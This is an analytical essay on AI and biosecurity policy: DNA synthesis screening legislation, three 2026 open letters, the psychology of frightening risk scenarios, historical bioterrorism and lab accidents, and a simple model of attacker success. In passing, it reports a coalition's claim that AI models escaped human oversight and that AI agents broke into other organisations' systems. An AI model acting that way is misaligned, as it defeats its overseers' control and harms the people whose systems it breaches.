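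The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee. Neither that bill nor a similar House bill had become law by November 12, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged their sponsors to merge them and aim for passage early in the next Congress. Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Their list includes reports, letters and a press release, but no act of Congress.

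An American law would also affect suppliers abroad, because American customers buy perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify.

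Even supporters do not expect complete coverage soon. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder whose founders signed the June letter, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) adds that policies should make it hard for an attacker to tell which companies might let an order through.

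### The September letter on AI standards

On September 16, twenty organizations and five individuals sent a letter to the leaders of the Senate. The letter is available from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that signed it. The other signatories include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, but no AI companies.

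The coalition bases its case on "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and on whistleblowers. It says that models have escaped human oversight and even committed cybersecurity crimes, and that companies have not been fully open about this. These are examples of loss of control and corporate secrecy, which DNA screening would not address.

The signatories want binding government safety standards for advanced AI, independent audits of the models, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. The June signatories, by contrast, wanted a consistent national standard for DNA, although they encouraged states to consider requirements based on existing guidelines.

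The coalition writes in its September letter that it "should now be clear" that the most advanced systems pose catastrophic and plausibly existential risks, but the letter does not explain how a break-in by AI agents could lead to human extinction. The incidents are better evidence for a more modest claim, that companies cannot always control their models and should not be the only ones checking them.

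Leaving out biology did not mean that the coalition opposed DNA screening. Two employees of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed, co-wrote *Competitive Compliance* in January, and another signatory, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores, had introduced a state screening bill in 2025. Still, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute had both put bioweapons first in their accounts of AI catastrophe. When the institute and the center's Action Fund asked for binding rules on AI companies, they could cite real incidents, but AI-assisted bioterrorism still had no known case.

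### Gates's December letter

In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Gates proposes seven steps for the first 100 days of the Congress that takes office in January 2027. He calls it "totally misleading" to compare AI's effect on society to that of personal computers and the internet.

Bioterrorism is one concern among many in the letter. *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) lists defenses against cyberattacks and biological threats as the last of the seven steps, after preparing for job losses and protecting children from AI companions. Some headlines gave bioterrorism more prominence. *IAs podem fazer 'ataque bioterrorista em larga escala', diz Bill Gates*, in the Brazilian newspaper Estadão, led with the "large-scale bioterrorist attack", while Marsano's headline quoted Gates on disappearing jobs.

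Gates wants an early warning system for biological attacks and cyberattacks, and a central body to coordinate AI policy. According to Faisal, Gates complained that it is often unclear "who has the lead on bioterrorism defense". DNA screening is not one of the seven steps, although it would fit under the seventh.

Unlike the June signatories, Gates also asks for rules on AI companies. They would have to share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models, as Fried (2026) reports in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*. He would also ban releasing sufficiently powerful models in forms that let people remove the safeguards, which would rule out open-weight versions. The ban fits his statement in January that a "non-government group" using "open source AI tools" to design a weapon was a greater risk than a natural pandemic, according to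 Fortune (2026).

Deciding which models are powerful enough to restrict is difficult because it requires evidence about uplift that researchers are still struggling to collect. Gates cites the five cases of possible weapons work that Anthropic disclosed in September. In the two that Faisal describes, a researcher spent weeks on experiments to adapt avian influenza to mammals, and someone redesigned toxins for a national program. Both cases are worrying, but they are better evidence that AI helps people with expertise or state backing than that it can train an amateur terrorist.

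| | June | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote or organized it | Two think tanks | A coalition of nonprofits | Gates |
| Main danger | Biological weapons | Loss of control, company secrecy | Job losses, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and others |
| Evidence about AI | Tests against virologists | Incidents and whistleblowers | Includes Anthropic's five cases |
| Duties for DNA companies | Screening, customer checks, records | None | Not among the seven steps |
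| Duties for AI companies | None | Binding standards, independent audits | Sharing evaluations, limits on open release |

### A practical request or a shifted burden

The June letter was much more useful to a lawmaker than the extinction statement that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed three years earlier, because it named a measure, nucleic acid synthesis screening, that companies already know how to carry out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) noted that many leading American firms already meet the standards in the Cotton–Klobuchar bill. Ben Brooks, a signatory at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called screening an "important and tractable issue", according to the center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026).

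The idea in the letter predates the warnings about chatbots. A federal advisory board recommended common screening standards, backed by conditions on federal funding, in 2006, and Soice and colleagues asked for universal screening in their paper on the classroom exercise. The new element was the public support of so many AI company heads. Amodei's requests to the Senate in 2023 had not included screening. The letter probably deserves little credit for the November policy, which carried out an order Trump had signed 13 months before the letter. Congress has not passed the law that the letter requested.

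The complaint that AI companies were passing the burden to another industry is understandable. The signatories describe AI as what is changing, but all the new duties would fall on companies that make DNA or the machines for it, so an AI company could support the letter without changing its own models. Quiroz-Gutierrez observed that the AI chiefs wanted safeguards against a threat "that their own technology has helped create".

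Many DNA companies wanted the law. Some suppliers skip screening to save money, which puts responsible competitors at a disadvantage (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). A universal requirement would remove that disadvantage, and much of the new cost would fall on firms that do not screen now. This gave Twist a good reason to sign, but it also calls for some caution about the company's support. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can afford to comply more easily than small ones and could gain from rules that keep competitors out, though free screening software reduces this problem.

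The signatories also did not ask Congress to be more lenient with AI developers. Amodei and two leaders of OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, later proposed restrictions and safety standards for AI, which Gates endorsed in his letter. The June letter is therefore better described as adding a burden for DNA companies than as removing one from AI companies. It probably had to leave out AI rules to attract such a broad coalition, whose members described themselves as having "a wide range of views on how to approach AI policy". Congress could grant every request and still have no say over which AI models companies release.

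## Why engineered-pandemic scenarios persuade the public and lawmakers

The signers of the June letter on DNA screening disagree about much of AI policy, and they called the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed". So the evidence alone doesn't explain why engineered pandemics worry so many of them, or why politicians responded to similar scenarios long before chatbots existed. Psychologists have studied for decades why some dangers frighten people more than others, but the classic experiments concern other hazards, such as nuclear power and plane crashes, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

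### How people judge frightening risks

In "Perception of Risk" (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, deadly and controllable they seemed. Two factors explained most of the differences. "Dread" covers lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe. "Unknown" covers dangers that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. College students and members of the League of Women Voters each ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings followed yearly deaths much more closely, ranked it 20th.

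An engineered pandemic would probably get high ratings for both dread and unfamiliarity. Slovic gave a recombinant DNA laboratory as an example of an unfamiliar system where a small accident could cause huge alarm, because people would see it as a sign of worse to come. But an AI that escapes human control is also new and deadly. Dread can therefore explain why a pandemic frightens people more than biased hiring software does, but not why so many lists of AI catastrophes begin with bioterrorism rather than a rogue AI.

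Memories of COVID-19 might explain why engineered-pandemic scenarios persuade the public and lawmakers. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, such as K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because words that start with K are easier to think of. Since 2020, most audiences have been able to picture a pandemic from their own experience.

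The memory of COVID-19 plausibly makes engineered-pandemic scenarios more persuasive, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Bostrom and Ord were already writing about engineered pandemics before COVID-19. The pandemic people remember was also not a terrorist attack. And if ease of recall were decisive, people would worry most about AI-assisted fraud, which many have come across.

Detail can also make a scenario more convincing than it should be. A story in which A and B both happen can never be more likely than A alone, but people often judge it to be. Tversky and Kahneman showed this in 1983 with 115 participants in a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union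 would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations, and their average was 0.47 percent. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving the forecasters a reason for it.

The Center for AI Safety's short story about a leaked AI model works in a similar way. Its plot has at least five steps, from the building of the model to the silent spread of the virus. If each of five steps had a 70 percent chance of following the one before, the whole chain would have about a 17 percent chance of happening. But the story is only one of many ways an engineered pandemic could start, and the chance of at least one happening is higher than the chance of any particular one.

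The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes another mistake in "Probability Neglect" (2002). When an outcome is horrifying enough, people give little thought to how likely it is. He asked a small group of law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from their drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the median offer was $25 for a risk of 1 in a million and $100 for a risk of 1 in 100,000. When he described it in gruesome terms, the median was $100 for both.

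Sunstein also drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. People offered a median of $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they offered $1 and $18. Someone who reacts to pandemics as these people reacted to shocks would be almost as alarmed by an estimate of 1 in 3,000 as by Ord's estimate of 1 in 30.

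*Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) reports the experiment most relevant to terrorism, which asked people what they would pay for different flight insurance policies. The average was $14.12 for cover against terrorism, $10.31 for mechanical failure and $12.03 for death from any cause. The last policy includes terrorism, so it can't be worth less than the first. The gap is only about $2 and the purchases were hypothetical, though Johnson and colleagues thought that real insurance markets show the same effects. By analogy, "a terrorist could use AI to start a pandemic" may alarm people more than "AI could contribute to a pandemic", although the second statement includes the first.

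### Why the example suits politicians

Lawmakers know how to deal with a bioterrorist. They can ban what he does, pay people to catch him and punish anyone who helps him. They don't have to decide whether a machine can have goals of its own, which experts still dispute. Amodei told senators in 2023 that the long-term risks were too abstract for lawmakers to tackle easily, and using a terrorist as the example is an obvious way to make the risk concrete.

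The threat of bioterrorism makes AI risk a matter of national security, which both parties accept as the government's job. AI risk in general divides them more. In September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Terrorism also worries more voters than AI does. In a March poll from Fox News (2026), 73 percent were extremely or very concerned about attacks by Islamic terrorists and 66 percent about AI. *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a poll for the group Defend Forgotten America found terrorism to be Americans' leading national security concern. Both terrorism polls came during a conflict with Iran, which may have raised the figures for terrorism.

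Governments also already have agencies and laws for biological attacks, so a politician can propose adding to them. Even a new rule, such as compulsory DNA screening, would have no effect that most voters would notice. Lawmakers have dealt with dangerous instructions before. Matsakis compares the debate about chatbots to one in 1995, when Senator Dianne Feinstein tried to ban bomb recipes from the internet a few weeks after the Oklahoma City bombing. Congress eventually outlawed sharing such recipes in narrow circumstances, apparently to little effect. The 1995 debate was about a weapon that had already killed people, whereas AI-assisted bioterrorism was hypothetical.

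These reasons are hard to separate, because a senator who likes that the example has a human villain probably also likes that it has bipartisan support. But they explain better than dread or gruesome detail why lawmakers would prefer this example to a rogue AI.

### President Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

The clearest case of a fictional plague influencing policy began at the end of 1997, when a molecular biologist at a retreat in Hilton Head, South Carolina, urged President Bill Clinton to read *The Cobra Event*, a thriller by Richard Preston. In the novel, a scientist releases an engineered virus in New York, and its victims claw out their eyes. The novel "badly spooked the president", Crowley wrote in *Germs*, a review of a book on biological weapons.

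Clinton asked John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, whether the plot of the novel *The Cobra Event* was plausible, according to two books quoted in an encyclopedia article on the novel. In April 1998 he discussed bioterrorism with scientists and cabinet members, and on May 6 the scientists delivered a report that called for stockpiling vaccines. Congress raised spending on preparedness for chemical and biological attacks by 39 percent that year, according to remarks by Clinton collected by the American Presidency Project, and some of the money went to the first civilian stockpile of medicines for such attacks.

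MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) called the plan an "exaggerated response to a work of science fiction". Time reported that people quickly debunked the idea that a virus like Cobra could exist. In January 1999 Clinton's counterterrorism coordinator, Richard Clarke, told reporters that the government knew of no imminent attack (American Presidency Project's *Press Briefing by Attorney General Janet Reno* (1999)).

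But Clinton had other reasons. In Public Papers of the Presidents' *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), he mentioned the size of the Soviet weapons programs, the Tokyo subway attack and Osama bin Laden's efforts to get chemical weapons. He said he found the novel interesting partly because the sources Preston named seemed credible. He also argued, as Amodei would a quarter of a century later, that a chemical attack would be horrible "but it would be finite", whereas a biological agent could spread. Clinton already had grounds to worry about the danger, and the novel probably made it feel urgent.

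Clinton was also careful about probability, at least in that interview. He said people "probably shouldn't be too worried" about an attack on an American city in the very near term, but that some group was highly likely to use or threaten to use a chemical or biological weapon in the next few years. Less than three years later, letters containing anthrax killed five people. Those attacks support his general warning, but they bore no resemblance to the novel's designer virus.

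The interviewers asked what he would say to skeptics who thought the Pentagon was inventing threats to get a bigger budget. He replied that he would be "the happiest man on Earth" if critics could call him a kook in 20 years because nothing had happened. His priorities make sense, since a wasted stockpile is better than a plague. But 20 years without an attack would be a poor test of whether he was right, because he would have given his own policies much of the credit.

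### The Dark Winter exercise

Hamre later ran the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, where he conceived the Dark Winter exercise. On June 22 and 23, 2001, former senior officials at Andrews Air Force Base played the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. Judith Miller, who had interviewed Clinton about *The Cobra Event*, was one of the journalists in the exercise. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* lists Tom Inglesby, who told senators about biological risks from AI in 2023, among the designers.

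In the script of the *Dark Winter* exercise (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), players got their information from briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips. Over about two weeks of simulated time, smallpox spread to 16,000 people in 25 states and reached 15 other countries, according to *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2002). Crowds fought over the last doses of vaccine as it ran out.

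Lakoff writes in *Unprepared*, a book on global health emergencies, that no decision by the players could have averted disaster. The designers had looked at 34 European smallpox outbreaks and based the exercise on one in Yugoslavia in 1972. They chose it because its transmission rate would produce a cascading crisis, not because that rate was the most likely. Barrett adds that the designers largely ignored the social conditions that had made the Yugoslav outbreak so severe, such as the marginalization of Kosovo's Albanians.

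The scenario's designers assumed that each patient would infect 10 others, about three times the historical average, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006), which summarizes a critique by the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg. This choice matters because infections multiply. In the third round of transmission, a single initial case leads to 1,000 new cases if each patient infects 10 people, but to 27 if each infects three. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention thought that even an average above two "cannot be demonstrated reliably", as Fox News reported.

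*Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* describes a CDC model in which the number of cases depends heavily on how many people each patient is assumed to infect. In one version, an attack that infects 100 people leads to 4,200 cases. If each patient infects only two people, there are 1,548 cases, even though the response starts 15 days later.

The Center for Health Security defends the exercise's rate of 10 new infections per patient. It points out that smallpox patients in Europe had the potential to infect 10 to 20 others, and that no outbreak had ever occurred in a population as mobile and as poorly protected as the United States population in 2001. This justifies including a rate of 10 as a bad case, but an audience that sees only the bad case can't tell how unlikely it is. In Atlantic Storm, a smallpox exercise in 2005, some of the same designers assumed that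 each of the first patients would infect three others.

Dark Winter impressed the people who saw it. After watching a video of the exercise at a hearing, a committee chairman said, "I felt like I've been in the middle of a movie". He had asked his staff how the country finally got the disease under control, and they told him it hadn't.

Still, the exercise alone did not change policy. Few people heard about it at first, and most who did were not very alarmed, according to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine. After the attacks of September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing. Scientific American reported that the government later planned to offer smallpox vaccine to 10.5 million people, partly on the basis of mock scenarios and mathematical models. Only about 40,000 civilians took it. The scenarios had helped persuade officials, but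 they did much less to persuade the health workers who would have to accept the vaccine's side effects.

Dark Winter exposed real weaknesses. The country had between 7 and 12 million doses of smallpox vaccine, and hospitals had no spare capacity for a large epidemic. These facts did not depend on the rate of transmission. But the organizers gave the attackers a working weapon, so the exercise was much better evidence about how well the country would cope with an attack than about whether anyone could carry one out.

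### What Americans fear about AI

Polls mostly show people worrying about AI risks more familiar than bioterrorism, so the bioterrorism example may not have taken hold with the public. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the polling company JL Partners asked more than 3,000 Americans about their top three concerns. AI-powered fraud came first, chosen by 37 percent, according to *Rising Concerns Over AI Scams and Their Impact* (2026), an unsigned blog post. In March, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In April, 63 percent of voters thought AI hurts privacy, according to *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026), a Fox News report.

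By the autumn, more Americans were alarmed about AI in general. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. In Chapman University's annual survey of fears, people were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism or climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

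One poll comes close to comparing worry about misuse with worry about loss of control. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 52 percent of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents harming it. This fits the idea that people find a human villain easier to fear. But the question was not about biology, and respondents who chose "people" might have been thinking of hackers, governments or AI companies. In the same poll, 74 percent said they trusted the leaders of AI companies little or not at all.

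The public is also willing to believe that AI itself could be dangerous. In the same poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Both polls followed a summer of widely reported incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. Advocates may have needed the example of bioterrorism to make AI sound dangerous in 2023, but they probably need it less now.

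These polls all come from universities, news organizations or a polling company, none of which campaigns for AI laws. Polls from advocates call for more caution. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules for AI, commissioned a survey of more than 2,000 registered voters. According to MacKenzie, in *Poll*, national security topped the voters' priorities for AI policy, and 76 percent thought it likely that foreign actors would use AI to harm the United States. These results support the political case for presenting AI risk as a security issue, but a foreign actor is not necessarily a terrorist, and the harm need not be biological.

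The wording of a question can also persuade. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, asked about government tests of advanced AI. It told respondents that the tests would check whether models "could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses" (AIPI (2026)). Respondents who support the tests may be reacting to bioweapons, to another listed danger or to the idea of testing itself.

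None of these polls shows that the bioterrorism example changes minds, let alone that it does so better than other examples. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read about a terrorist with a chatbot, an escaped AI, fraud, or an unrelated topic, then compare the groups' support for the same law, ideally again a few weeks later. Experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms don't test this. For now, the psychological explanations are reasonable guesses based on how people react to other dangers.

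### A scenario can be vivid and well founded

Explaining why people find a danger frightening does not show that the danger is small. Seat-belt campaigns used frightening pictures, and seat belts save lives. Slovic warned against dismissing public fears as ignorance. When laypeople worry about control, catastrophe or who bears a risk, they are considering things that yearly death counts leave out. Past deaths are an especially poor guide to a disaster that has never happened.

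An unlikely pandemic can also justify a lot of effort to prevent it. Donald Henderson, who led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, said of smallpox that "the likelihood of an attack is small", but that one would be "a real catastrophe". The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. If a pandemic that would kill 10 million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, and a measure that halved the risk would prevent an expected 5,000 deaths a year.

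If a pandemic that would kill 10 million people has a 1 in a million chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year. A defense of the scenario based on expected deaths is therefore only as good as its estimate of that chance. Frightened people tend to neglect probability, and a video of dying patients looks the same however small the chance is.

The precision policymakers need depends on what they want to do. Clinton's stockpile of medicines could help in outbreaks that no terrorist caused, and DNA screening is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the chance of an attack is quite low. A permanent ban on open-weight models, or the kind of surveillance that Bostrom discussed, requires much stronger evidence because the burdens would be large and certain even if nobody ever attempted an attack.

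## Lone attackers, state programs and laboratory accidents

The value of such measures also depends on who is most likely to start a pandemic. In their 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that 15 countries had developed biological weapons in the twentieth century and that some still have programs. But they wrote that "a more significant risk may come from non-state actors", and named Aum Shinrikyo, the Islamic State group and "simply disturbed individuals". They were writing about a future in which they expect AI to have made such people more capable. So far, governments and careless laboratories have done far more harm with pathogens than terrorists have.

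### What terrorists have managed

Hendrycks and colleagues report that Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and left 5,800 "seriously injured". Counts of the dead range from 12 to 14, but the figure for serious injuries is about a hundred times too high. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, counts 54 people severely injured and 980 moderately affected. The 5,800 probably includes nearly everyone who reported an injury, since the Tokyo police received 6,226 such reports, according to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*. As that title suggests, some milder injuries were not trivial.

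The weapon was the nerve agent sarin, which Aum had also used the year before in Matsumoto, killing eight people. The cult also had a biological program, the largest known outside a government, but it failed repeatedly. In 1993 Aum released anthrax in Tokyo but caused no known cases of the disease. Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that these failures did not deter the cult.

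The cult Aum Shinrikyo succeeded with chemistry and failed with biology, with the same people, money and wish to kill. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of terrorism offers, and it suggests that biology was harder. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, led a study of the cult that drew on interviews with members, some of them on death row. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said that a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, but that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Aum is therefore decent evidence that some people want mass death and that a lack of skill can stop them, though it does little to show that terrorists can start a pandemic.

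The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five of them. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at an Army laboratory and died in 2008 before he could be tried. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker acted alone but had a government's training, equipment and pathogens, so a chatbot would have had little to teach him.

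Nobody has done anything comparable since. Scientists interviewed for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss project, said the letters were the only large-scale misuse of biological research so far, although many of the tools had been around for years. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several prominent Americans predicted after Aum's attacks that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. They were not predicting the effects of AI, so their mistake doesn't show that today's forecasts are wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence beyond a plausible scenario and a date.

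### What governments and laboratories have done

A state carried out the worst biological attacks of modern times. During the Second World War, the Japanese army spread plague and other diseases in China, killing thousands of people at least.

The Soviet Union ran the largest known program. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly expanded its work, including attempts to engineer smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, about 13 times as many as the anthrax letters did. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

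Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, but influenza often does. In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus that had disappeared 20 years earlier came back and infected millions of people. It was almost identical to strains from around 1950, whereas a virus circulating all that time would have changed a great deal. Most researchers therefore suspect it escaped from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Nobody had engineered it, and probably nobody intended harm.

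The origin of COVID-19 is unsettled. Many virologists think the virus passed naturally from animals to people, while some intelligence agencies lean toward a research accident, mostly with low confidence. If it was an accident, laboratory research has already caused a pandemic that killed millions; otherwise, the 1977 influenza is still the worst such case.

Smaller accidents are common. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a woman. In 2004 two researchers in Beijing caught SARS at work. The virus spread outside the laboratory, and the mother of one of them died. Most recorded accidents infect one person or nobody, and the records are surely incomplete, because staff fear blame and institutions fear losing money.

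Since 1945, the known releases that spread from person to person have been accidents, and the known terrorist attacks have used agents that do not spread easily. Secret state programs may have done things unknown to outsiders. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's (2026) summary of a biosecurity workshop noted how rarely anyone has used biological agents for war or terrorism, and how uncertain outsiders are about state programs. Specialists at the workshop had "a clearer sense of risk and danger than of extant threat".

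Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, told Axios in *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that the scenario to worry about most is an accidental release from a deliberate program, not a state's decision to attack. Sverdlovsk was such a release, but the pathogen was not contagious.

### A chain of steps

There are far fewer powerful actors than weak ones, so it isn't obvious which group is more likely to cause a disaster. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, then at Oxford, built a simple model of this question in *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* (2020).

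In their model, an actor has to complete every step in a chain that ends in the release of a pathogen. The actor's chance of completing each step depends on its power, which covers skill, money, equipment and staff. This chance follows an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for the strongest. The number of actors follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in power reduces the number of actors by the same factor. If n(x) actors have power x and each has a chance p(x) of completing any given step, the expected number who complete all k steps is n(x) × p(x)^k.

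When causing a disaster takes many steps, weak actors are so unlikely to complete them all that their far greater numbers cannot make up for it. Sandberg and Nelson concluded that if a biological disaster occurred, a powerful actor would probably be behind it. But if technology removes steps, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

### Ten steps, with numbers

Suppose an attack takes ten steps. A novice with a 0.3 chance of completing each step completes all ten about 6 times in a million. A skilled team with a 0.8 chance at each step succeeds about 11 percent of the time. The team is about 18,000 times as likely to finish, even though it is less than three times as likely to complete any one step.

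Suppose that AI raises the novice's chance to 0.5 at every step. The novice's chance of finishing rises about 165-fold, but only to about 0.1 percent, and the skilled team is still 110 times as likely to succeed. Removing steps also narrows the gap. With five steps instead of ten and no AI, the team's advantage would shrink from 18,000-fold to 135-fold.

Which group is the more likely source of an attack also depends on how many people are in each group and how many of them try. An example with invented figures has a million novices and 1,000 skilled teams.

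| Assumptions | Expected successes, novices | Expected successes, skilled teams | Likelier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI; 1 in 1,000 of each group tries | 0.006 | 0.11 | Skilled teams, 18 to 1 |
| AI raises novices to 0.5 per step; 1 in 1,000 of each group tries | 0.98 | 0.11 | Novices, 9 to 1 |
| AI raises novices to 0.5 per step; only 1 in 100,000 novices tries | 0.01 | 0.11 | Skilled teams, 11 to 1 |
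| AI raises novices to 0.5 and teams to 0.9 per step; 1 in 1,000 of each group tries | 0.98 | 0.35 | Novices, 3 to 1 |

So AI can make novices the greater danger even while each one remains very unlikely to succeed. But skilled teams are again the greater danger if novices are much less willing to try, or if they give up much sooner. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula, in which risk is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm from each success. It gives no values for attempts or harm in biology. The comparison also depends on harm, since a skilled team could probably make something worse than a novice could.

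The example could mislead because it leaves out that real attackers may have several routes past an obstacle and can try again. A novice who gets two independent tries at each step, with a 0.3 chance each time, has a 0.51 chance of completing the step. The second try would then raise the chance as much as the AI does in the example. However, Aum kept trying and still failed, probably because second attempts are not independent of the first. Somebody who doesn't understand why an experiment went wrong is likely to repeat the mistake, and a chatbot that can diagnose failures would help most in that situation.

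The steps are also unlikely to be equally hard. If a novice has a 1 in 10,000 chance at one of them, perfect help with the other nine leaves the overall chance at 1 in 10,000. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that the hardest step is the main limit on an actor.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that making sure a new pathogen would actually spread is one such step, because it takes a large testing program. He concludes that only well-resourced people who intend harm could cause the worst outcomes. He says Sandberg and Nelson placed most of the danger among graduate students and biohackers, but they concluded nearly the reverse, so he agrees with them more than he realizes. His argument is persuasive about new pathogens but less reassuring about old ones, such as the 1977 influenza virus, which infected millions.

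Some writers have used the model to argue that AI is dangerous even if it helps only a little. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) divides an attack into seven steps and judges that ESM3, a protein design tool, could make four of them easier, which in effect shortens the chain. The paper acknowledges that this judgment is subjective. It also doesn't specify how much easier each step becomes, or for whom. If the hardest step is among the other three, easing these four may change very little.

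### Should the warnings focus on lone actors?

The best reason to focus on lone actors is that deterrence does not work on all of them. A government that started a pandemic would risk retaliation, and its own people would catch the disease. Someone who wants to die, or to end the world, may not mind either prospect. States have also historically preferred weapons that do not spread, because they want to control whom they hit.

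*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the risk to terrorists. It estimates that a state is about as likely to release a catastrophic pathogen on purpose as to start a nuclear war on purpose, and that accidental or unauthorized releases account for more than 80 percent of the risk from state programs. It assigns only about 5 percent of the total catastrophic risk to well-meaning scientists, because a pathogen that could kill a large share of humanity would probably need someone to combine many harmful traits deliberately. The post describes past bioterrorism as "extremely rare and fortunately wimpy" and explains this by the limits of technology, which AI may remove.

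That explanation of why the past could be a bad guide is coherent, but the post warns against taking the percentages literally and says they rest partly on "vibes". The explanation also has to account for all the trained biologists who already have the technology and never attack anyone. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that studies long-term risks, told Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer was that most people don't want to commit it and that "they're busy."

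Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. With AI's help, a disgruntled virologist is more likely to succeed than an untrained person. In a 2022 list of new biological risks in CTC Sentinel, the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin put insiders first, then groups that hostile states support, then people who experiment irresponsibly, and did not include amateurs with a grudge.

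*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Seventy percent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years, mainly by lowering the barrier for less-skilled people and states.

An expert can reasonably say both that AI makes the most difference to novices and that virologists are more worrying. In the ten-step example, AI helps the novice far more than it helps the team, but an individual novice is still much less dangerous.

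A lone attacker is not necessarily untrained, although the usual scenario assumes both. Ivins, if he was guilty, acted alone and was highly trained. The argument about deterrence applies equally to a suicidal virologist and a suicidal amateur, and the virologist needs much less help. So even someone who accepts that argument has no reason to concentrate on people without training.

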